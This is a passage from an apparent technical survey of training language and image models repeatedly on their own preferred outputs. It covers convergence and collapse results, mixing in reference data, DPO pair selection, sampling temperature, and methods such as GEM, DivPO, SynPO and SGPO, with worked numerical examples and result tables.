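new average of exp(r) ≥ old average of exp(r) + ((K − 1)/K) × Var(exp(r)) / exp(r_max),

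where the variance is taken over the old model's answers, and r_max is the highest reward available to the starting model.

To prove the bound for two candidates, let a and b be the values of exp(r) for two random answers from the old model. The user picks the first with probability a/(a + b), so the average of exp(r) rises by half the mean of (a − b)²/(a + b). The denominator is at most 2 × exp(r_max), and the mean of (a − b)² is twice the variance of exp(r), which gives the bound.

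In the running example, exp(r) is 13.5 for A, 1.5 for B and 1 for C. Its starting average is 2.5 and its variance is 13.5, so the theorem guarantees that the average rises by at least 0.5. The actual rise is 0.93. The bound ties improvement to variance, as Zhang and Ranganath's formula for win rate does, but it is a lower limit instead of an exact result and uses an exponential scale. The ordinary average reward also rises, because each round favors higher-reward answers, but the theorem doesn't give the size of that increase.

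The average of exp(r) can never exceed exp(r_max), so its increases over all rounds have a finite sum. The variances must then also have a finite sum and therefore approach zero, although they can grow at first, as the running example shows.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that, if the starting model gives the highest-reward answers any probability, the model converges to those answers alone, in their original proportions. If two equally good versions of A started with probabilities 0.06 and 0.04, the final model would give only those two, 60% and 40% of the time.

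This happens faster with more candidates per round. As K grows, each round comes closer to multiplying every answer's probability by exp(r), so t rounds give the ideal RLHF solution with β = 1/t. In the running example, A's share would reach 92% after two such rounds, compared with 29% when users choose between two candidates.

*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeated best-of-n also converges to a model that no other model beats more than half the time. The proof assumes that preferences come from a reward, so it does not cover cyclic preferences like those in rock, paper, scissors.

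Ferbach and colleagues illustrated convergence with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, the ten-class image set that Wei and Zhang also used. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images and then trained on 2,500 picked by a simulated user, whose reward was five times the probability that a classifier gave to "airplane". Within ten rounds, nearly all the images were airplanes.

In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This reward was not tied to any particular class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became steadily more uneven. Repeated annotation can therefore turn a slight, unintended bias in the judge into a large change in the model.

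### Adding reference data in every round

Mixing some fixed data into each round can prevent this collapse. The reference data might be human work or answers from the starting model. If users choose among K candidates and their picks make up less than 1/K of the training data, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model's KL divergence from the reference distribution never exceeds

−log(1 − λ × (K − 1)),

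where λ is the ratio of picks to reference data. With two candidates and one pick for every two reference answers, λ is 1/2 and the limit is log 2, or about 0.69. Average reward, again on the exponential scale, also stays above its starting value. When the researchers trained the image generator on this ratio of picks to real pictures, the classes stayed about equally common, and the reward rose before leveling off.

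The reference data also limits improvement. Suppose the running example's starting model supplies two thirds of the training data in every round, and winners from the latest model supply the rest. A's share levels off at about 15%, and the win rate over the starting model levels off at 52.4%, which is less than a single round achieves without reference data. If the starting model supplies only a tenth of the data, A's share levels off at about 88% and the win rate at 82%, but little of the original variety remains.

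Yang and colleagues mix models by multiplying powers of their probabilities instead of pooling their answers. With suitable settings, repeated best-of-n then converges to a model that balances a high win rate against a low KL divergence from the starting model.

### Preferences that change with exposure

These results assume that people's preferences stay the same from round to round. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption. They cite evidence that AI writing tools change the tone of people's writing and that biased tools can shift users' opinions. In their model, users' preferences move slightly towards the average features of the generator's output after each round.

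Suppose a model gives answer X 55% of the time and answer Y 45%. The two are equally good, but users prefer whichever they see more often, so the chance that they prefer X equals its current share. Over six rounds, X's share rises from 55% to 57%, 61%, 66%, 74%, 83% and 92%. Users at each stage prefer the new model to the old one, but users who had never seen either answer would notice no improvement. If X had started at 45%, Y's share would have grown instead.

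Wei and colleagues prove that when all the training data comes from user picks, every possible answer can be an end point of this process. If the model already gives one answer often enough, and users' tastes are close enough to that answer's features, the model ends up giving only that answer. But with enough reference data in each round, the process has a single end point, whatever the initial tastes.

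Their main experiment used CIFAR-10 images again. When users initially preferred airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95% in 20 rounds. Cats likewise came to dominate the output when users initially preferred cats. But these users' preferences were strong from the start and changed slowly, so fixed preferences would have had much the same effect, as they did in Ferbach and colleagues' experiment. The experiment shows that initial preferences can determine the outcome, but it gives little evidence about how much the change in preferences contributed.

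When real images made up 90% of each training set, the classes stayed close to equal under both initial tastes. This agrees with the theorem but is not guaranteed by it, because with the sharpness of choice used in the experiment, the paper's formula guarantees a single end point only if user picks make up less than about one part in ten billion of the data. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case and that much larger shares can work.

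Choosing the reference data carefully can reduce how much of it is needed. In one experiment, researchers wanted each of four image classes, which they treated as expensive to collect, to remain at 8% or more of the output. Using equal numbers of real images from all ten classes failed when real images made up half the training data, but worked when they made up 80%, at a cost of 65,600 in the researchers' units. A mixture designed to protect the four classes worked with only 33% real images, at a cost of 44,043.

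### Repeated training of language models

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B repeatedly on their own answers to problems in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. After initial training on supplied solutions, each model wrote 50 answers per problem in every round. The researchers compared three methods: imitating the correct answers, using DPO to prefer correct answers to wrong ones, and alternating between the two. They labeled answers by checking them against known solutions, so the results measure correctness rather than people's preferences.

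Accuracy generally rose, but it leveled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. On GSM8K, repeated imitation raised LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy by 12.3 percentage points to 53.9%. LLaMA-3-8B gained less but reached 69.1%. DPO and the alternating method worked best when more than half of a model's sampled answers were correct after the initial training, and imitation worked best when fewer were.

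Later versions of Mistral-7B solved problems that the initially trained version had missed, but the initial version could solve nearly all of them when given up to 64 attempts. The extra rounds had mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, as we would expect from reweighting.

Both the correct and the wrong answers also became less varied in wording, meaning and the equations they used. Preference diversity also shrinks once a model solves a problem nearly every time, because nearly all its answers receive the same label.

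To test generalization, Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on GSM8K and tested it on algebra problems from the harder MATH collection. Repeated imitation and the alternating method reduced accuracy on these problems, while repeated DPO increased it. The relative gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest problems grew under all three methods. The researchers conclude that DPO improved on simple problems at the expense of complex ones, but the gap can widen even when accuracy rises on both. If accuracy rose from 50% to 60% on easy problems and from 20% to 21% on hard ones, the relative gap would grow from 0.60 to 0.65.

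In *Llama 2*, Meta trained successive versions of the model on the highest-scoring answers from the previous version. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines in poems, even though overall performance had kept improving. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. Meta reports that this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably, but gives no figures.

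The largest gain can come in the first round, rather than in a later one as in the running example. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) reports an average improvement of about 10% in the first round and about 3% in each later one, even though the share of generated examples usable for training rose from 19% to 43%. The model in that study was learning to judge answers about images, not to write them. Its early gains may have been larger because the starting model already judged fairly well, or because the first round taught it something simple, such as the required format. In Song and colleagues' experiments, where models filtered their own answers, the useful signal was also largest at the beginning.

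### Near-ties in successive batches

If repeated training reduces preference diversity, annotators should find it increasingly hard to choose between a model's answers. *Llama 2* reports this trend in more than 1.4 million comparisons, which Meta collected in 14 weekly batches using better versions of the model as they became available. Annotators also rated how much better the preferred answer was. Over time, "negligibly better" and "unsure" became much more common, while "significantly better" became less common. *Llama 2* attributes the change to the difficulty of choosing between two equally good answers.

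A model can learn little from answers that are nearly tied. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs they rated "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those rated "negligibly better" or "unsure". Preference variance also limits the possible gain, so if no answer beat any other more than 55% of the time, one round of preferred-answer fine-tuning could add at most a quarter of a percentage point to the win rate.

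However, the prompts also changed, since Meta asked annotators to start with fairly simple ones and move on to harder ones. The average answer grew from 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last. Annotators may have been less certain because the prompts were harder or the answers took longer to compare, even if the answers differed as much in quality as before.

New prompts and new samples can also keep adding information. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes repeatedly improving chat models in a commercial product, reports that each batch of annotations captured fairly distinct preferences. Newer batches did little to improve the reward model's predictions on older ones, but didn't make them worse. This suggests that later annotations didn't just measure the same preferences again. The result doesn't show how much the chat model could still gain from them, because a reward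 model can learn something new from each batch even as the differences between answers become smaller.

To separate these explanations, annotators would need to judge each new version of the model on the same set of prompts. Comparing each sampled answer with two others would then be enough to estimate how much preference diversity remained.

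## Ways to obtain more useful differences between answers

One round of fine-tuning on preferred answers improves a model more when the judge prefers some answers to others. Zhang and Ranganath therefore suggest increasing the preference diversity of the answers sent for annotation. But following this advice can produce a worse model.

Suppose a model's answers are all equally good, and the developer widens the sampling so that 20% of them are bad answers that lose to every good one. The average preference is now 0.6 for a good answer and 0.1 for a bad one. The variance of these averages across answers is 0.04, so after one round of training the model should win 58% of comparisons with the widened model, and it does. But 4% of the trained model's answers are still bad, while the original model gave no bad answers, so the trained model wins only 48% of comparisons with the original.

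If the extra 20% were better than all the other answers instead of worse, the variance would be exactly the same.

| The extra 20% of answers | Win rate over the widened model | Win rate over the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Always lose to the rest | 58% | 48% |
| Always beat the rest | 58% | 68% |

Added spread helps only if it includes better answers, and a developer can check this by comparing the trained model with the original one.

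Not many better answers are needed, because selection removes bad answers quickly. Suppose a share g of the samples beat the original answers, a share b lose to them, and the judge always picks the better answer. Training on the best of n samples then gives a win rate over the original model of

0.5 + [1 − (1 − g)^n − b^n] / 2.

With n = 2 and 20% bad answers, the developer breaks even if about 2% of the samples are better than the originals. With n = 4, the same mixture reaches 53.8%. So a sampling method can be worthwhile even if it lowers average quality.

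### Better preferred answers or worse rejected ones

DPO also uses the rejected answers, but Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that bad ones add little. Varying the quality of the rejected answers hardly changed performance when the preferred answers were kept fixed, while improving the preferred answers with the rejected ones fixed raised it consistently. Better preferred answers also helped when the quality gap within each pair stayed the same.

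Their theory gives a reason. If the preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently, the ideal DPO model gives each answer a probability proportional to

p(y) × (share among preferred answers / share among rejected answers)^(1/β).

When β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the starting model, this is the distribution of the preferred answers. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is unreasonable to expect DPO to produce answers much better than the preferred ones.

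That conclusion is too strong when β is small. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and the better one makes up 60% of the preferred answers. If the rejected answers are drawn from the starting model, DPO's target probability for the better answer is 60% when β is 1 and 98% when β is 0.1. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, DPO also trained models to give better answers than the preferred ones in their training pairs. Finding a better answer is still much more useful than widening the gap by making the rejected answer worse.

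### Sampling more randomly

The simplest way to get more varied answers is to raise the sampling temperature. The model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Unlikely tokens become more common when T is above 1 and rarer when it is below 1.

Sampling at a higher temperature can bring out good answers that the model rarely gives, but it also makes mistakes more likely, and they add up over a long answer. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the model chooses a sensible token with probability 0.999 and a mistaken one with probability 0.001 at every step. An answer of 200 tokens then has an 82% chance of containing no mistake. At a temperature of 1.5, the chance is 14%.

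Experiments have found problems with both very low and very high sampling temperatures. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports that raising the temperature widened the reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers but had little effect on the average reward of the sampled answers. At low temperatures the two answers were too similar for the model to learn much from them, and at high temperatures the model sampled more text that it would not normally write. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, found that quality dropped sharply when they adjusted the temperature to get more varied descriptions of fictional people. The two studies may disagree about quality because they covered different temperature ranges, with a default of 0.6 in the first and 1 in the second.

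A narrower gap between preferred and rejected answers can also produce a better model. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) ran three rounds of DPO on Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google model, at different temperatures. Lowering the temperature to about 0.9 improved the final model because the rejected answers became harder to tell from the preferred ones. Below that, the answers were too alike to give a useful preference, and training got worse. The threshold differed between models, so a developer would have to find it by experiment.

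*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) proposes a way to get variety without the extra mistakes. The model first samples the intent of its answer at a high temperature, then writes the answer at a lower one. In a test with DPO, this gave higher rewards than using one temperature throughout, at the same level of variety in wording, and the gain was more than 25% at some high levels of variety. On another benchmark, using two temperatures made no difference.

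### Drawing more samples and choosing pairs

Sampling more answers to each prompt makes rare good answers more likely to turn up, though it does not change which answers the model can produce. To save on labeling, developers usually have a reward model score the samples, which introduces the reward model's errors.

After scoring the answers, developers usually pair the best with the worst for training. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) tested other pairings and found that training worked best when the rejected answer scored about two standard deviations below the mean reward, rather than being the worst available. With that rejected answer, results improved as the preferred answer's reward rose. Training on pairs with only a small gap in reward helped little.

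This advice matters only when the developer draws many samples. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of five samples is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and it takes about 30 samples for the worst to average two standard deviations below. With fewer samples, the worst answer is usually not extreme enough to cause the problem.

*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds for using pairs in which one answer has both a much higher reward and a much higher probability under the model than the other. Such pairs make DPO converge faster. But if the model already strongly favors the better answer, the label mostly confirms that preference, so faster convergence need not mean a better final model.

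Choosing pairs in these ways increases contrast without adding answers. It can also distort the training data, as in the earlier example where discarding identical pairs made the model worse. Even when selection works, the benefit may be modest, as it was when Guo and colleagues chose prompts by preference variance.

### Keeping variety during fine-tuning

Before collecting any preferences, developers can also try to preserve the variety that a model tends to lose when it learns to imitate example answers. In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to the usual training loss. Each time the model sees an example, the loss raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of all the others. Training on "I like coffee" therefore makes "tea" less likely after "I like", although "tea" is also a sensible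 continuation. The loss keeps favoring the correct token until that token has all the probability.

GEM takes probability mainly from the tokens the model currently considers most likely. In its simplest form, it stops as soon as the correct token is the most likely one. The tested version is more gradual, and ideally produces token probabilities proportional to those in the data raised to the power 0.7. If the training data continued a sentence one way 90% of the time and another way 10% of the time, the ideal probabilities would be 82% and 18%.

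With unlimited data, sampling a conventionally trained model at a temperature of about 1.4 would give the same distribution as GEM. GEM's practical advantage must therefore come from how it learns from limited data, when the usual loss can make a model concentrate too heavily on the training examples.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GEM and with the usual loss on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with answers from several models. They then compared the results on chat questions and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

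| Measure | Usual loss | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, one answer | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| Code, one answer | 32.7 | 32.6 |
| Code, at least one success in 100 attempts | 75.5 | 82.5 |

On the chat questions, a reward model also picked the best of 32 answers, and GEM's win rate against GPT-4 was 3.1 percentage points higher than with the usual loss. GEM needed about half as many samples to match the usual loss. Single answers were about equally good, so the additional variety must have included some better answers, which the bad-answer example shows is necessary.

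These experiments measured only selection among samples. Li and colleagues treat the best-of-n results as an estimate of how much the model could improve by learning from its own selected answers, but leave that training for future work.

### Rewarding rare good answers

DivPO, a method by Lanchantin and colleagues, preserves variety during preference training. It samples a pool of answers to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. It labels the most unusual high-scoring answer as preferred and the most typical low-scoring answer as rejected, then trains on the pair with DPO. An answer can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability or if it contains words that are rare in the pool.

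A setting called ρ determines how many answers qualify as preferred or rejected. When ρ is 0%, only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers do, as in ordinary DPO. When ρ is 10%, the preferred answer can come from the top tenth of the range of scores, and the rejected one from the bottom tenth.

The researchers first asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent people with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. More than 10% of them were called Astrid. To measure variety, the researchers divided the number of different names, cities or occupations by the number of correctly formatted outputs, and averaged the three results. The starting model's figure was 24.1%. Training with fresh samples at every step lowered it to 8.5% with DPO and raised it to 54.1% with DivPO. The starting figure is somewhat inflated because fewer than half of that model's outputs had the right format, and a smaller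 set contains fewer repeats. All three models' outputs received about the same reward model scores.

A harder test used models trained to suggest keywords for a story, and the original Llama model wrote the stories. The training data came from 100 samples per prompt.

| Source of the keywords | Different words in 16 stories | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
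| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

More variety came with a lower reward. None of the DivPO settings beat the starting model on both measures here, but some did when the researchers evaluated the keywords themselves.

DivPO makes rare good answers more common, which could make them easier to sample in later rounds. But it is designed to increase variety among answers with similar rewards, and a judge who likes those answers equally provides no preference diversity. The experiments measured variety and quality after training, so they do not show whether another round of annotation would improve the model more.

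### Answers from other models

A developer whose model rarely gives good answers can get them from a stronger model. If judges prefer the stronger model's answers to the original model's 80% of the time, a model that imitates those answers perfectly will beat its starting self 80% of the time, even without selection. For one round of fine-tuning on the preferred answers among the model's own samples, the target win rate is at most two thirds.

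A model may not learn to write like a stronger one, so *InCo-DPO* has the stronger model write only the opening tokens, four by default, and lets the model in training continue. With fewer than ten such tokens, the reward rose significantly, and the answers remained nearly as typical of the model in training as before.

*Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares several sources of training pairs. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0.

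| Training pairs | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| Best and worst of five own samples, four rounds | 11.6% | 14.2% |
| Answers from several models (UltraFeedback) | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| Self-rewarding, four rounds | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| SynPO, four rounds | 34.0% | 32.1% |

The model's own samples produced the smallest improvement. This comparison is confounded because GPT-4 labeled the UltraFeedback pairs, while smaller reward models scored the model's own samples. The self-rewarding method also began with answers and judgements written by GPT-4 Turbo.

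### Revising answers before labeling

Dong and colleagues' method, SynPO, improves the model's answers before using them as the preferred answer in each pair. It starts from 18,000 prompts with answers by GPT-4 Turbo. In each round, a copy of the starting model learns to turn the current model's answers to these prompts into GPT-4 Turbo's. This copy then revises the current model's answers to new prompts. The model is then trained to prefer the revised answers to the starting model's own answers, using only pairs whose reward-model scores differ by enough.

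SynPO adds better answers, but the improvement depends partly on GPT-4 Turbo. When Dong and colleagues trained Llama3-8B to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's 18,000 answers directly, its win rate rose from 5.4% to 20.1%, more than half of SynPO's total gain. Further preference training, which treated GPT-4 Turbo's answers as better than the newly trained model's own, raised the win rate to 24.6%.

Preference training without the imitation step gave only 11.6%. The pairs had the same excellent preferred answers, but these were very different from what the model would have written, which probably made them harder to learn from.

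GPT-4 Turbo was also the opponent and the judge on AlpacaEval 2.0, so some of the measured improvement may come from matching its style more closely. Other tests gave mixed results. On the GSM8K math problems, SynPO raised Llama3-8B's score from 51.9 to 55.7 but lowered Mistral-7B's from 34.7 to 31.1. The researchers suspect that the smaller reward model used with Mistral filtered out fewer wrong answers.

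In *SGPO* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2025), the model being trained revises its own answers. First, GPT-4 Turbo is given one of the model's answers and a better reference answer, and is told to improve the model's answer while staying close to its wording and not exceeding the reference in quality. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the improved versions to the originals about 87% of the time. The model learns to revise from these examples and from some answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch.

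The model then answers about 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts and revises each answer while able to see a reference answer. DPO trains it to prefer the revision to its first attempt. With Llama3-8B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 7.3% to 20.6%, compared with 14.3% for ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback. With Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 5.8% to 25.2%, compared with 9.2% for ordinary DPO.

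Lee and colleagues also tested whether the revisions worked better than the reference answers themselves.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Length-adjusted win rate, Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Starting model's answer | 7.5% |
| Reference | Answer by the model that learned to revise | 15.0% |
| Revision | Answer by the model that learned to revise | 20.6% |

The revisions were more probable under the model than the references, so they should have been easier to learn. But GPT-4 Turbo also preferred them to the references about 70% of the time. The last two rows therefore don't show whether the revisions helped because they were easier to learn or because they were better.

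The first two rows suggest that learning to revise improved the model before preference training used any revisions. This affects how to interpret another of the paper's comparisons, in which a separate model did the revising and Llama3-8B reached only 9.0% or 9.4%, depending on the examples used to train the reviser. Lee and colleagues credit the full method's advantage partly to using one model to both answer and revise. But that model also learned directly from more than 11,000 examples written by GPT-4 Turbo, while in the other versions only the separate reviser learned directly from such examples.

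Both papers describe their methods as self-improvement, since the model writes the training pairs. But the limits on how far a model can improve from its own samples do not apply here, because the revisions contain information from GPT-4 Turbo and the reference answers.

### New prompts

New prompts can reveal differences that the old ones did not. If annotators have no preference among a model's answers to half the training prompts, replacing those prompts with others that produce as much spread as the remaining half doubles the average preference diversity.

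As with bad answers, the larger figure can be misleading. Suppose a model gains ten percentage points on newly written puzzles in one round, but its users ask only for recipes. They benefit only if what the model learns from the puzzles carries over to recipes. A developer should therefore measure the result on the prompts that users send.

SynPO generates prompts as well as answers. The model learns to write a prompt from three keywords. Two come from a real prompt and one from an unrelated prompt, so the model also learns to ignore words that do not fit. For new prompts, SynPO takes the keywords from paragraphs of web text. The resulting prompts were less similar to one another than those in UltraFeedback and two other collections.

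Dong and colleagues separated the effect of the prompts from that of the revised answers by training Llama3-8B for one round on 20,000 prompts from each source.

| Prompts | Best and worst own samples | Revised answers |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 7.8% | 23.8% |
| Self-Instruct, an earlier method of generating prompts | 9.1% | 21.7% |
| SynPO | 9.2% | 24.3% |
| SynPO and UltraFeedback combined | 14.2% | 23.4% |

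Revising the answers added between 9 and 16 points, whichever prompts the model trained on. Changing the prompts mattered less, except that combining the two sources helped when the model trained on its own samples. The single-round figures for revised answers are well above the 10.6% that Llama3-8B reached after the first round of the main experiment. The setups evidently differed, so comparisons within the table are safer than comparisons between the two experiments.

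When a model already answers the existing prompts well nearly every time, harder prompts help, provided it sometimes succeeds on them. One way to make harder prompts is to join familiar problems, as in *Composition-RL*. If the model almost never succeeds, it may need outside help, such as the teacher's solutions that Cai and colleagues used.
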